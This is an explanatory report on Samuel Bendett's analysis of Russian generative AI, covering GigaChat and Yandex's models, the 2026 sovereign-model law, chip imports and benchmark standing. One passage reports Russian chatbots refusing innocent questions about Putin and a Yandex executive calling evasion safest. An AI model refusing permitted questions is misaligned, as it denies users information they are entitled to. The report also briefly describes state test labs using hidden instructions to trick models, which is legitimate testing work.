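# Samuel Bendett on Russian generative AI: GigaChat, YandexGPT and military interest

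## Who Samuel Bendett is and what his judgments rest on

Samuel Bendett is an analyst of Russian military technology who specialises in uncrewed vehicles and artificial intelligence (AI). Since well before ChatGPT appeared, he has followed what the Russian state and its Ministry of Defence (MoD) say about AI and how closely their practice matches it. Russia's best-known chatbots are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and those that run on the YandexGPT models of the technology company Yandex. Bendett writes about military AI in general, but much of what he says about Russia's wish to rely less on Western technology, its need for foreign chips and its armed forces' plans for AI also applies, or seems to apply, to chatbots.

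Bendett is an adviser in the Russia Studies Program at CNA. *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (Bendett, 2021) describes CNA as a federally funded research centre that serves the US Department of the Navy and other defence agencies. He is also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and a senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), both Washington think tanks. According to CSIS's biographical page, *Samuel Bendett*, he previously worked at the National Defense University and for the US Congress, and he advises a Pentagon information centre on Russian military autonomy and AI. His degrees are in politics and in law and diplomacy, and he is not a computer scientist. He writes about what the Russian armed forces say, buy and test, rather than how well a given model answers questions.

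### Language models and the Russian launches

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable, and repeats this across all the training text. Further training on examples of good answers turns the text predictor into a chatbot. To reply to a user, the model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text so far and predicts again until the answer is complete.

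All this takes a lot of arithmetic. Developers run it on accelerator chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of operations at once.

Most of the AI Bendett writes about is not generative. A drone that recognises a tank, for example, uses a network that takes in an image and returns a label. Both kinds of AI need chips, data and engineers, so some of his conclusions also apply to generative AI. But whether a Russian drone can find its own target is weak evidence of how good a Russian chatbot is.

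The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *How Russia is losing the AI race*, an article for the Russian business outlet The Bell, Mironenko writes that Russian companies became seriously interested in language models after ChatGPT's success. Their developers then concluded that the future lay in general text generation rather than models trained for single tasks, and in the transformer, a design that lets a model take in its whole context at once.

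The first Russian rivals followed within months. In March 2023 the company Sistemma presented a competitor for professional users, which CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, presumes to be a variant of a Stanford University model. Sberbank began closed testing of GigaChat in April. Yandex introduced YandexGPT in May and has put generative AI into its voice assistant, Alice. Yandex has called its models Alice AI since October 2025, and anyone can download the weights of a 2026 GigaChat model with 432 billion parameters from ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

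### His texts, from 2018 to 2026

Bendett was writing about Russian AI several years before these products appeared. *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (Bendett, 2018) discussed President Vladimir Putin's remark that the country that masters AI will "get to rule the world". Some observers had read the remark as a hint at secret breakthroughs, but Bendett looked at the spending figures. Russia was investing perhaps 700 million rubles (about $12.5 million) a year in AI, and even the 28 billion rubles expected by 2020 would be a fraction of what American and Chinese companies spent.

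He then worked on a CNA project that tracked the field through newsletters every two weeks and a final report, CNA (2021), which he co-wrote. The project page, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, reports that Russia may not be a primary driver of AI innovation but gives priority to investing in AI and exploiting it. A podcast from the same year, Mind Matters' *Samuel Bendett on AI Development in Russia*, covered entrepreneurs, universities, drone swarms and deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people. Of the listed topics, deepfakes are the closest to generative AI.

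In April 2022, about seven weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and seven months before ChatGPT's release, Bendett published *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* in Defense One. The article covers sanctions, the emigration of IT workers, and the gap between the high-tech war Russian generals had described and the one they were fighting. It mentions chatbots once, in a list of university research topics, and describes them as programs that process text and voice messages and resolve users' problems without a human. It also cites a single deepfake, aimed at discrediting the Ukrainian government, as the only overt sign of Russian military AI beyond remote-controlled machines.

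The text closest to the subject is *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023), which the Azure Forum, an Irish security think tank, published on 4 May 2023, when GigaChat was a few weeks old. Nearly all of the article deals with AI as an aid to commanders and as a controller of uncrewed vehicles, with a "human in the loop" who takes the final decision. Bendett discusses generative AI in one sentence near the end, where he names ChatGPT and observes that Russian military academics were publicly "relatively mute" about its effects. He also lists natural language processing, the general name for software that handles human language, among the uses of AI that Russian military thinkers already recognised. Much of that software is older and simpler than an LLM, so the phrase is weak evidence of interest in chatbots.

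*Roles and Implications of AI in the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict* (Bendett, 2023) appeared on the website Russia Matters on 20 July. It compares the two armies' use of AI and finds more evidence for Ukraine's, much of it involving American companies such as Palantir, Clearview AI and Primer. The article does describe language software in military use, but on the Ukrainian side, where Primer's AI analysed unencrypted Russian radio traffic.

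Bendett's longest treatment of the subject is CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West*, published in May 2024. He forecasts that Russia will lag behind the United States and China in the near to middle term but still cause the West real trouble. He also notes that the Russian government emphasises AI in information and cyber operations. Generated text and images would be useful for both, though the published summary does not specify what kind of AI he means. He discussed the report on a podcast of the Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point. According to the announcement, the episode would cover Russia's progress, the effect of sanctions and what military leaders want from AI on the battlefield. In an interview with Fox News, he said he expects AI to work alongside human operators in analysing data for nuclear command, and he discussed Russia's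 skill at getting round sanctions.

A Business Insider article of 7 March 2025, which CSIS lists among Bendett's press appearances, ought to show what he thinks of GigaChat. *While the US and China compete for AI dominance, Russia's leading model* (2025), a notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, identifies that model as GigaChat MAX. According to the notice, experts blamed the model's lag on a lack of innovation, a weak private sector and the war. Neither the CSIS page nor the CSET notice attributes any of this to Bendett, so it should not be credited to him.

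Bendett's later interviews are mostly about drones. The exception is an exchange in *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*, a December 2025 interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen for International Policy Digest. Jacobsen described how developers of language models supplement human writing with synthetic data, text that the models themselves produce, and asked whether armies could do the same with battlefield recordings. Bendett thought some extrapolation from the recordings was possible but did not know how anyone would do it, and said the question was "better posed to someone who works directly with AI technology".

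His most recent comments on Russian AI as a whole are in World Finance's *Russia's other AI war*, from the spring of 2026. He credits Russia with strong mathematicians and programmers, calls hardware its old weakness, and criticises the state's internet restrictions for cutting Russian developers off from Western applications, databases and algorithms. By August he had returned to the subject of the front line, in a podcast announced in CNAS's *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line* (2026).

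Bendett does not name GigaChat or YandexGPT in any of these articles, in the published summary of the CNAS report or in his quoted interviews. Any judgment of the two systems based on his work is therefore an inference from what he says about Russian technology in general.

### How he reads Russian sources

In the introduction to the CNAS report, Bendett says he works mainly from public statements, announcements and analyses in Russian, both in the general media and in the writing of serving and retired officers, scientists and academics around the MoD. He can also draw on some official documents, such as the ministry's concept for developing and using weapons with AI, which it adopted in July 2022 and which became public at the United Nations in March 2023. A programme for military robots, launched in 2014, is classified, so when Bendett writes for CNAS that it "no doubt" covers autonomy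 and AI, he is making a reasonable guess.

This kind of reading shows what Russian officers think AI is for, which rival programmes worry them and where they expect money to go. It is much less useful for showing what works. Writing for CNAS, Bendett concedes that there is often a significant gap between what Russia says about its military capabilities and what it can do, and that the same is probably true of AI. He complained to Fox News about the shortage of trustworthy intelligence and the heavy reliance on government statements.

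The supply of material has also shrunk. Before 2022, he told Jacobsen, Russian military publications discussed AI fairly openly. Now he sometimes needs a VPN, which disguises a user's location, or semi-restricted sources to find anything new. The academic papers that still appear are "generally superficial". Three quarters of a paper on military AI may consist of summaries or translations of Western sources about American and NATO programmes.

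Bendett's reliance on open sources limits what he can conclude. In both of his 2023 articles he reported that the MoD had set up an AI department in September 2022, and in July he took it as evidence that the military was centralising its work. In December 2025 he told Jacobsen that the ministry had announced a military AI centre in 2022, apparently the same body, and that "we've heard nothing more about it". Open sources cannot show whether the department failed or is working in secret.

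Where evidence is lacking, Bendett reasons by analogy. In the same interview, he said that if Ukraine is training AI on battlefield data, one has to assume that Russia is too, since Russian officials said before 2022 that they meant to use AI for data analysis, decisions and uncrewed systems. This is a sensible planning assumption for a defence ministry, but it is thin evidence, because Bendett is inferring a capability that nobody has observed from Russia's pre-war intentions and Ukraine's practice. He showed the same caution in his 2022 article, where he wrote that the lack of visible Russian AI "does not mean AI isn't used".

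Civilian chatbots are easier to check, because outsiders can test a model whose weights are public rather than rely on what its maker or the Kremlin claims. Finding out whether the army uses such a model, and for what, still takes the kind of reading that Bendett does.

### The Lancet claims

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it has a target and then dives into it. In June 2023, Russian-language Telegram channels reported that the Lancet-3 was using convolutional neural networks, which are suited to images, to sort and analyse images from its camera in flight. One Lancet would supposedly scout, detect a target and send the picture to a second, which would strike.

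Bendett granted that the claim "may sound technically credible" and then compared it with what Russian units were doing. ZALA and Orlan-10 drones usually scouted for Lancets, so the two-Lancet team did not fit ordinary practice. He also considered the KUB-BLA, a related drone that had raised fears in 2022 that it could pick targets by itself. Russian forces used it rarely and often to little effect, and nothing in its record confirmed the ability. He noted that such claims often come without definitive proof or even an admission from the MoD. He concluded only that it was difficult to tell whether the Russian military was using AI in this way.

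He treated the Marker, an uncrewed ground vehicle, similarly. In tests in 2021, a group of Markers had allegedly crossed difficult terrain without drivers. He thought that in Ukraine a Marker was more likely to be parked as a base for tethered reconnaissance drones than to drive itself to targets it had chosen.

Bendett's general picture from 2023, when he saw few if any visible examples of Russian AI at work in the war, is now out of date. In the spring of 2026 his CSIS colleague Kateryna Bondar argued that Russia had probably deployed a fully autonomous uncrewed system in combat, a claim she defends in CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators cited by the New York Times found that a commercial Nvidia minicomputer had guided the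 drone and that no human had picked its final target.

Neither report settles what the Lancets of 2023 could do, and Bendett's doubts about them were fair on the evidence he had. The later cases do show a drawback of his approach. An analyst who waits for practice or an official admission to confirm a claim will seldom fall for a boast, but he may be late to notice a capability that its owner does not publicize. Bendett seems aware of this. He told Jacobsen that the Russians do not publicly acknowledge the V2U, an AI-equipped drone, and that what he knew about it came mainly from Ukrainian sources.

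## What makes a Russian language model "sovereign"

The Russian government wants its own language models as part of a wider demand for "technological sovereignty", which took shape after the invasion of Ukraine. In his article for the Azure Forum, Bendett described this as less dependence on imported Western technology and more ability to produce key high-tech systems, including AI, at home. A Russian company can achieve the first without the second by replacing an American product with a Chinese one, and several of the best-known Russian language models come close to this case.

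According to Bendett, the motive is that Russia's leaders believe they are in a technological competition with the other leading powers for the country's survival. They also see constant Western efforts to "hack" into Russia's military, economy and culture. MoD officials regard AI as a tool that can target whole societies by changing the content, speed and volume of the information people receive. Bendett did not apply this to chatbots, but the same concern easily extends to them. People ask chatbots about history and politics and often accept the answers without question, so a government with these fears will care who trained them.

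### What officials want from a Russian chatbot

At a Moscow conference in November 2023, Putin complained that some Western generative models were biased and ignored Russian culture, and he called their monopoly in Russia dangerous, according to The Moscow Times.

Two years later Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chief executive of Sberbank, told Fabrichnaya and Bryanski of Reuters that countries with their own national language models were forming a new "nuclear club". He wanted Russia to have at least two or three original models, rather than "retrained foreign models", for sensitive areas such as online public services, healthcare and education. Vedyakhin has a commercial interest in this distinction, since Sberbank trains its own model from scratch while its main Russian competitors start from Chinese ones.

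At the AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026, Putin called for models trained on domestic values. Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026) reports that without them, he expects AI to suggest foreign values to millions of people. He said this concerned the sovereignty of "our thinking" as well as of technology, and asked public bodies and scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more training material. Vedomosti's *Что сказал Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026) notes that he also warned that Russia must not end up cut off from technology by others.

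In the same speech, Putin backed away from his remark about ruling the world, which Bendett had examined in 2018. He now holds that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, according to RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). This view is convenient for Russia, which does not have the newest models.

To address Putin's worry about being cut off, Russia needs models that nobody abroad can shut down. Controlling a model's values, his other worry, requires a say over the text it learns from and the people who correct its answers.

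### Which parts are Russian

A model can be domestic in some respects and foreign in others. Its owner and the data centres that run it and store users' data may be Russian, while the training text, the weights, the architecture (the design of the network) and the chips may each come from abroad. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, find that the foundations of Russian models are largely foreign and mostly Chinese, and that the hardware is also foreign.

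| | GigaChat | Alice AI LLM | T-Pro 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Sberbank (state-controlled) | Yandex (private, with government-approved investors) | T-Bank (private, with government-approved investors) |
| Starting weights | Random | Qwen3-235B, from China's Alibaba | Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba |
| Architecture | Modelled on DeepSeek's | Inherited from Qwen | Inherited from Qwen |
| Chips | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign |

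GigaChat has the best claim to be home-grown. *GigaChat Family* (GigaChat team, 2025) describes an early open version, a "mixture of experts" model. An ordinary network uses all its weights to process every fragment of text. In this version of GigaChat, nearly every layer has 64 small sub-networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each fragment. Two further experts process every fragment. The model has 20 billion parameters but uses only about 3.3 billion at a time, so it needs the memory of a large model and roughly the arithmetic of a small one. This is attractive to a company short of chips. The developers report that it trained twice as fast as conventional models of similar size, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, and answered with 40% less delay.

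The GigaChat team took part of this design from an earlier DeepSeek model. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that the developers also acknowledged DeepSeek V3 as an inspiration, and Kuteynikov and Popovets add that the latest version handles context in the style of Qwen. This borrowing creates little dependence, because DeepSeek published its design and cannot take back what Sberbank's engineers have learned from it.

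The training text is less Russian than the label "home-grown" suggests. The early open model learned from web pages that were about 64% English and 26% Russian, along with books, scientific articles and a public collection of program code. Its Russian character comes more from the last stage of training. Professional trainers wrote and graded dialogues for this stage, and the developers used about 250,000 examples. A company can also train a Chinese model this way.

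### Starting from someone else's weights

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights. The model's first predictions are random too, and most of the computing goes into teaching it grammar, facts and how to write code. A developer who copies the weights of Qwen into a network of the same shape skips most of this training, because the model already has those abilities, many of which don't depend on a particular language. The developer then continues the training on Russian text, which shifts the predictions towards Russian usage, and afterwards trains the model on examples of good answers.

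Yandex says that a full training cycle for Alice AI LLM takes "an order of magnitude less time" when it starts from Qwen3-235B weights instead of random ones, as quoted by bne IntelliNews. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that T-Bank puts its own saving at up to 90% of the cost. Yandex had already used a smaller Qwen model for YandexGPT 5 Pro. The telecoms company MTS also built its Cotype models on Qwen, and tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe found that the online retailer Wildberries' model is based on Qwen.

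Alibaba cannot disable weights that Yandex has already downloaded to its own servers. But a company that builds on another developer's weights cannot repeat the first stage of training, and it has no full record of the training data. The Russia Program points out that DeepSeek's models follow the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive topics. Further training can correct such a slant, but only if the developer notices it.

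Yandex also depends on Alibaba for its next generation of models. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, Yandex could keep improving the ones it has, but it would eventually have to pay to train a model from scratch or fall behind.

The Russia Program overstates its case when it repeats reports that Sberbank's models are also Chinese models with extra training and argues that Russian companies cannot train large models from scratch. The GigaChat team has published the details of its own training run, and Novaya Gazeta Europe found no underlying Qwen model when it tested GigaChat.

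### What the 2026 law requires

Putin signed Russia's first law on large AI models on 26 July 2026, and it came into force on 1 September. A draft from March would have covered AI in general, including the rights of individuals. Lawyers and businesses criticised it heavily, and a narrower bill replaced it in June. The law covers "large foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters that can serve as a basis for other software. As Kuteynikov and Popovets observe, this threshold is low enough to include small open models that run on local hardware as well as the largest commercial ones, and the law may also cover foreign models offered to Russian users.

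The law creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the requirements that both share:

- The developer must be a Russian legal entity in which the state or a Russian citizen without a second nationality controls more than half the votes. (Another firm's lawyers, Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, put the threshold at half or more of the capital.)
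- The data centres that process requests and store data must be in Russia and belong to a Russian entity.
- The model must pass a check against Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

The categories differ in how much a developer may borrow. For a sovereign model, a Russian company must control every stage of development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training, which rules out anything built on Qwen. A national model may contain foreign components under an open licence, as long as a Russian company determines and changes its essential characteristics. In a post on a Russian Linux forum, *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта»*, praseodim (2026) interprets this as permission to start from a foreign model, and the lawyers' summaries are consistent with that. While the bill was still in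 parliament, Antipov (2026) matched Sberbank with the sovereign category and Yandex with the national one in *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»*.

Yandex cannot be quite sure that its models will qualify as national, because the government has not yet listed the "essential characteristics". Pepeliaev Group gives a model's structure as one example, and Alibaba, not Yandex, determined the structure of Qwen. A strict list could exclude the models the national category seems meant for, though the government has little reason to make the list that strict.

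The wording on sovereign models is also open to interpretation. Antipov (2026), in *Российский ИИ по обязанности. Минцифры назвало четыре сферы, где хочет ужесточить правила*, reports that Maksut Shadaev, the digital development minister, says developers must create them entirely with domestic technology and without borrowed components. Taken literally, this would exclude GigaChat, which runs on foreign chips. But the law firms' summaries include no requirement about chips, and Shadaev expects developers to register at least two sovereign models and several national ones in spring 2027. The rules on both categories take effect only on 1 March 2027, so no Russian model is legally sovereign yet.

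The values check is the least settled part. Antipov (2026), in *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки*, describes a draft procedure from the summer. The developer first tests its own model, then submits the results with a description of the architecture and the filters. An accredited laboratory tests the model with a set of questions and uses hidden instructions to try to trick it into breaking its own rules. The laboratory's report goes to a government commission, and the digital ministry makes the final decision. The security service, the FSB, helps to draw up the criteria. A presidential decree already lists the values, but nobody has yet worked out how a laboratory can measure "justice" or "historical memory".

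Approval brings developers state support, preference in public procurement and access to government data. A copyright exemption also lets them train approved models on works that they obtained lawfully or that are freely available to the public. According to the forum post, makers of other models get no such protection. The law does not ban foreign models, but the government may reserve certain uses for sovereign and national ones. Systems that already contain another large model on 1 March 2027 can keep it until September 2032 if the data stay in Russia.

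### Refusals and censorship

The values check will apply to chatbots that already avoid many political questions. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Yandex's Alice and the social network VKontakte's Marusia would not discuss the status of Donetsk and Luhansk or the killing of civilians in Bucha. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* reports that he found ChatGPT more forthcoming because it at least gave both sides. Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, replied that avoiding an answer was safest, because a bad one would probably have led to a ban.

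Fadeyev's colleague Igor Ashmanov took a different position. He objected to giving children competing accounts of Bucha and said that a child "should have one answer". Yandex was under pressure from people who disliked its silence but disagreed on what should replace it.

In Meduza's December podcast *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), the researcher Anna Ryzhova explains why GigaChat and Alice AI still refuse even innocent questions about Putin. These examples don't measure how often the chatbots refuse, but they come from both leading products and are more than two years apart.

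A model's refusals are weak evidence of what it has learned, because a separate filter may be producing them. According to Antipov's August article, the largest Russian developers already use tools that block forbidden requests and check answers. A company can put such a filter around a Chinese model as easily as around its own, so training from scratch gives Sberbank no extra ability to censor.

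Some officials want AI models to do more than withhold answers. Meduza quotes the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport, who said on 2 December 2026 that the state must quickly build its preferred ideology into AI. He said over 50% of Russian AI users depend on foreign models. The state has made Western chatbots harder to access but has not banned them. Abroad, it presents itself as a champion of AI ethics and promotes its ethics code at BRICS, the group of large emerging economies. So far it is offering principles, which is weak evidence that other countries want Russian models.

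### The case for national models and its price

Supporters of national models first cite the need to protect state data. Vedyakhin says the rules forbid uploading confidential information to a foreign model. That is a good reason to keep officials off ChatGPT, which sends their questions to servers abroad, but a weak one to reject Qwen running on a Russian server, because the data never leave the country.

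The fear of a cut-off has a real basis, since Microsoft, Oracle and SAP left the Russian market within months in 2022. But it, too, is an argument only against services that run abroad.

Shadaev argues more convincingly that programmers can inspect and rework open-source software, whereas the makers of open AI models withhold some components or information. A hospital or power station that depends on such a model has to trust whoever trained it. This favours training models from scratch, at least for the most sensitive uses.

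The evidence that homegrown models handle Russian better is mixed. In results that the GigaChat team published in 2025 for MERA, an industry-backed set of Russian-language tests, the company's best model scored 0.670, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.642 and just behind DeepSeek V3 at 0.677. Among the smaller models, though, T-Bank's T-lite, built on Qwen, scored 0.552 and the open GigaChat only 0.512, so a model does not have to be Russian in origin to work well in Russian. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's more recent tests, GigaChat was also weaker than its Qwen-based rivals and could not solve some fairly basic tasks.

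The main objection to the law is that its requirements cover ownership, location, origin and values, but not how well a model works. Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch and a prominent lobbyist for the Russian IT industry, argues that the law will entrench Sberbank and Yandex and keep the country behind. Large companies have told the government that free open models are sometimes better than domestic ones. Shadaev accepts this but says Russian developers need customers and revenue to improve.

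Shadaev's ministry wants to make sovereign and national models compulsory, with some exceptions, in education, healthcare, public administration and critical infrastructure. An organisation that uses a sovereign model could run an open foreign one alongside it, so that everyone could compare their performance. This is a sensible safeguard because it would show what users lose when a domestic model is weak. The government has not yet decided, and some of those it consulted want to allow only sovereign models. By Shadaev's forecast, that could leave Russian schools and hospitals with as few as two models to choose from.

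## Dependence on foreign chips, and whether it holds Russia back

A model can meet the 2026 law's requirements on ownership, data and values and still run on chips that no Russian factory can make. Bendett has treated this as a central weakness of Russian AI since the spring of 2022. The point matters most for language models, which need far more computing than the software in a drone. Taken together, his Defense One article of April 2022 and the CNAS report of May 2024 make this argument:

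1. Russian AI grew up on imported hardware and software and on cooperation with foreign universities.
2. Sanctions, export controls and the departure of foreign companies cut off much of that supply.
3. Many IT workers left, because of the economic damage, opposition to the war, or both.
4. The state is responding with import substitution, investment funds, training and closer ties with China, but this makes up for only part of the loss.
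5. Russia will therefore lag behind the United States and China in the near to middle term, though it will keep AI capabilities that cause the West trouble.

Bendett became less pessimistic between the two texts. In 2022 he thought the damage "may be too much" for a young industry, but in 2024 he wrote that war and sanctions were constraining Russian AI "to a certain extent". The later judgment has proved more accurate, since Sberbank and Yandex launched all their chatbot models after the cut-off.

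The 2022 article also contains evidence that Russia was behind before the sanctions. In 2021, Russia's AI industry already suffered from staff shortages, weak venture capital, dependence on imports and slow adoption by business and government. In a government poll that year, only about 64% of Russian AI specialists were satisfied with their working conditions. Russia's lag today therefore does not prove that the sanctions work. For them to be working, chips would have to be scarce enough to limit what developers can train.

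### What Russia can make and what it can buy

Chipmakers describe each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, and a smaller number means more circuits in the same area. Leading AI chips are at about 3 nanometres. According to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, Russia's industrial roadmap sets a target of 28 nanometres by 2030. The rest of the world had that technology in 2011. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Russia has no access to these machines, according to *Russia's AI industry fuels the war* (2026), by the Ukrainian think tank Kontur. Russia will therefore not be able to replace imports with competitive training chips of its own this decade.

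Russian companies buy Western chips instead. In December 2025 the manufacturer Delta Computers presented the Sprut XL, which it markets as the country's most powerful AI platform. Sokolov found that its data sheet lists Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200 accelerators, all of which are under export bans. The company's founder has admitted that "for now, we are on foreign chips".

Sberbank also uses Nvidia chips. The MERA rankings entry *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) lists 32 Nvidia H100s as the test hardware. Nvidia began shipping the H100 only after the invasion, so the developers must have bought or rented these chips despite the export controls.

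Kontur estimates that about $4 billion worth of export-controlled chips of all kinds have reached Russia since 2022. In 2023, about 90% of Russia's microelectronics imports passed through China. In 2024, more than $416 million worth of computer equipment and servers arrived through India alone. Bendett told Fox News that Russia would probably keep its access to certain technologies as long as it had open trade with countries such as China and India.

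Mironenko puts the price of an advanced GPU at $30,000 to $40,000, before the extra cost of getting it into Russia. At $40,000 each, the Indian figure of $416 million would cover about 10,000. Much of that money must have gone on ordinary equipment, so the number of GPUs that came this way in 2024 was probably much lower.

Grey imports are also slow and expensive. Kontur reports that sanctioned microelectronics cost twice their pre-war price and that new technology arrives late. Mironenko adds that nobody in Russia had stocked up on GPUs before the war, and that developers could not rent them at home once the Western providers had left. This hurts small companies most, because a Russian start-up has to own the accelerators it uses, while start-ups elsewhere can rent a thousand for a month.

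### People and money

There is less evidence on emigration. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, attributes part of Russia's technological gap to the departure of "huge numbers of specialists" but gives no figure. One of Mironenko's sources knew of at least a few people in important positions on Yandex's language-model team who had gone to work abroad, some at OpenAI. Another put the departures down to better pay and more satisfying work. Some of these people might have left even without the war.

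Even a few departures can hurt, because the teams are small. *GigaChat Family* credits only eight people with the main stage of training and its data. But small teams also mean that a company can continue if it keeps a few dozen good engineers. Sberbank released three flagship versions between March and November 2026, so emigration has evidently not stopped its work, though it may have slowed it.

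Kiselev attributes the problem to Russian institutions. He recalls a 2016 forum in St Petersburg where Loren Graham, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that Russia invents well but fails to turn inventions into businesses. Graham blamed weak property rights and the lack of political competition and independent courts. "You want the milk without the cow," he told his hosts. Kiselev's modern example is Nebius, which Yandex's founder set up in the Netherlands and which now supplies Microsoft with AI computing power. He argues that no company based in Russia could win such a contract, even without sanctions, because clients fear that the Russian state would access their data.

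This helps explain why Russian AI attracts so little private money. But China is a counterexample to Kiselev's conclusion that regimes run by a small circle are destined for technological stagnation, and he himself credits DeepSeek with transforming the global economy. Weak institutions and sanctions more likely reinforce each other, because chips cost twice as much and few investors are willing to pay for them. High interest rates add to the problem, as the machine-learning author Valery Babushkin told Mironenko.

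### Which models Russia can afford to train

A rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are fragments of text, and active parameters are the weights a model uses to process each token. For each token, every active weight requires about two operations to make a prediction and, during training, about four more to calculate how to adjust the weight.

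The small open model in *GigaChat Family* has 3.3 billion active parameters and was trained on about 9.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 1.9 × 10²³ operations.

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations per second for 16-bit numbers. Chips are idle much of the time until data arrives or other chips finish their work, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and the whole run takes about 5,400 H100-days. A cluster of 256 would finish it in three weeks.

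Sberbank's flagship models are much larger. GigaChat 3 Ultra has about 36 billion active parameters, according to salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*. SourceForge's product listing, *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, gives 14 trillion training tokens, but that figure does not come from the developers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of 2024, is a useful comparison because Meta published its figures. The leading American companies no longer do so, so the last row of the table assumes a training run ten times the size of Llama's, which is probably a low guess for 2026.

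| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | H100-days | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Cost of those chips at $40,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open GigaChat | 3.3 billion | 9.5 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 5,400 | 60 | $2.4 million |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | 36 billion | 14 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 87,500 | 970 | $39 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 million | 12,200 | $490 million |
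| Assumed frontier run, 2026 | – | – | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 11 million | 122,000 | $4.9 billion |

The costs leave out experiments, failed runs, electricity and the Russian mark-up. Newer accelerators are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them, but the choice of chip does not change the ratios between the runs. The assumed frontier run takes about 125 times as much computing as GigaChat 3 Ultra.

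Russia can afford a model like GigaChat 3 Ultra. Front companies can bring in a thousand accelerators, and a state-controlled bank can pay for them. Before the launch of GigaChat 4 in November 2026, Vedomosti reported that experts put its development cost at 4–6 billion rubles, roughly $50–70 million, which is of the same order. A frontier training run is out of reach, because its chips alone would cost more than all the export-controlled chips that Kontur estimates Russia has obtained since 2022.

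The chip shortage limits the size of Russian models more than Russia's ability to build them. Bendett's phrase "to a certain extent" describes this well. The shortage also explains why Yandex and T-Bank start from Chinese weights, since a company that cannot spare a thousand accelerators for three months can still retrain Qwen.

Answering users' questions takes chips as well. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra has 702 billion weights, which take up 702 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model needs at least nine of them just to load. If the government makes domestic models compulsory in schools and hospitals, these services will compete with training for the same imported chips.

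### How far behind the models are

Estimates of the lag range from a month to five years. The shortest come from Sberbank, where Vedyakhin spoke of six to nine months in November 2025. In October 2026 Dmitry Solntsev, who runs the bank's Siberian branch, said GigaChat was about a month behind the latest DeepSeek, down from a year at the start (WEK, *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка*, 2026). Independent developers are more pessimistic. Babushkin told Mironenko that Russia was already "about a generation and a half" behind. Sokolov found in December 2025 that a website run by a government-linked centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China.

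The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Solntsev compared one product with one Chinese rival, while the Higher School of Economics assessed the whole field of generative AI. Sberbank's managers also have a product to sell. The university centre works for the government, which makes its admission more credible, though reporting a large gap can also help justify high spending.

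Benchmarks are narrower but firmer evidence. In 2025, Sberbank's GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.670 on MERA, fourth among the models compared in *GigaChat Family*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with 0.682, well below the human score of 0.852. salute-developers then claimed first place for an early version of GigaChat 3 Ultra, with 0.683. In March 2026, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra reached 0.712, but MERA places it only 22nd because other developers' models had improved too.

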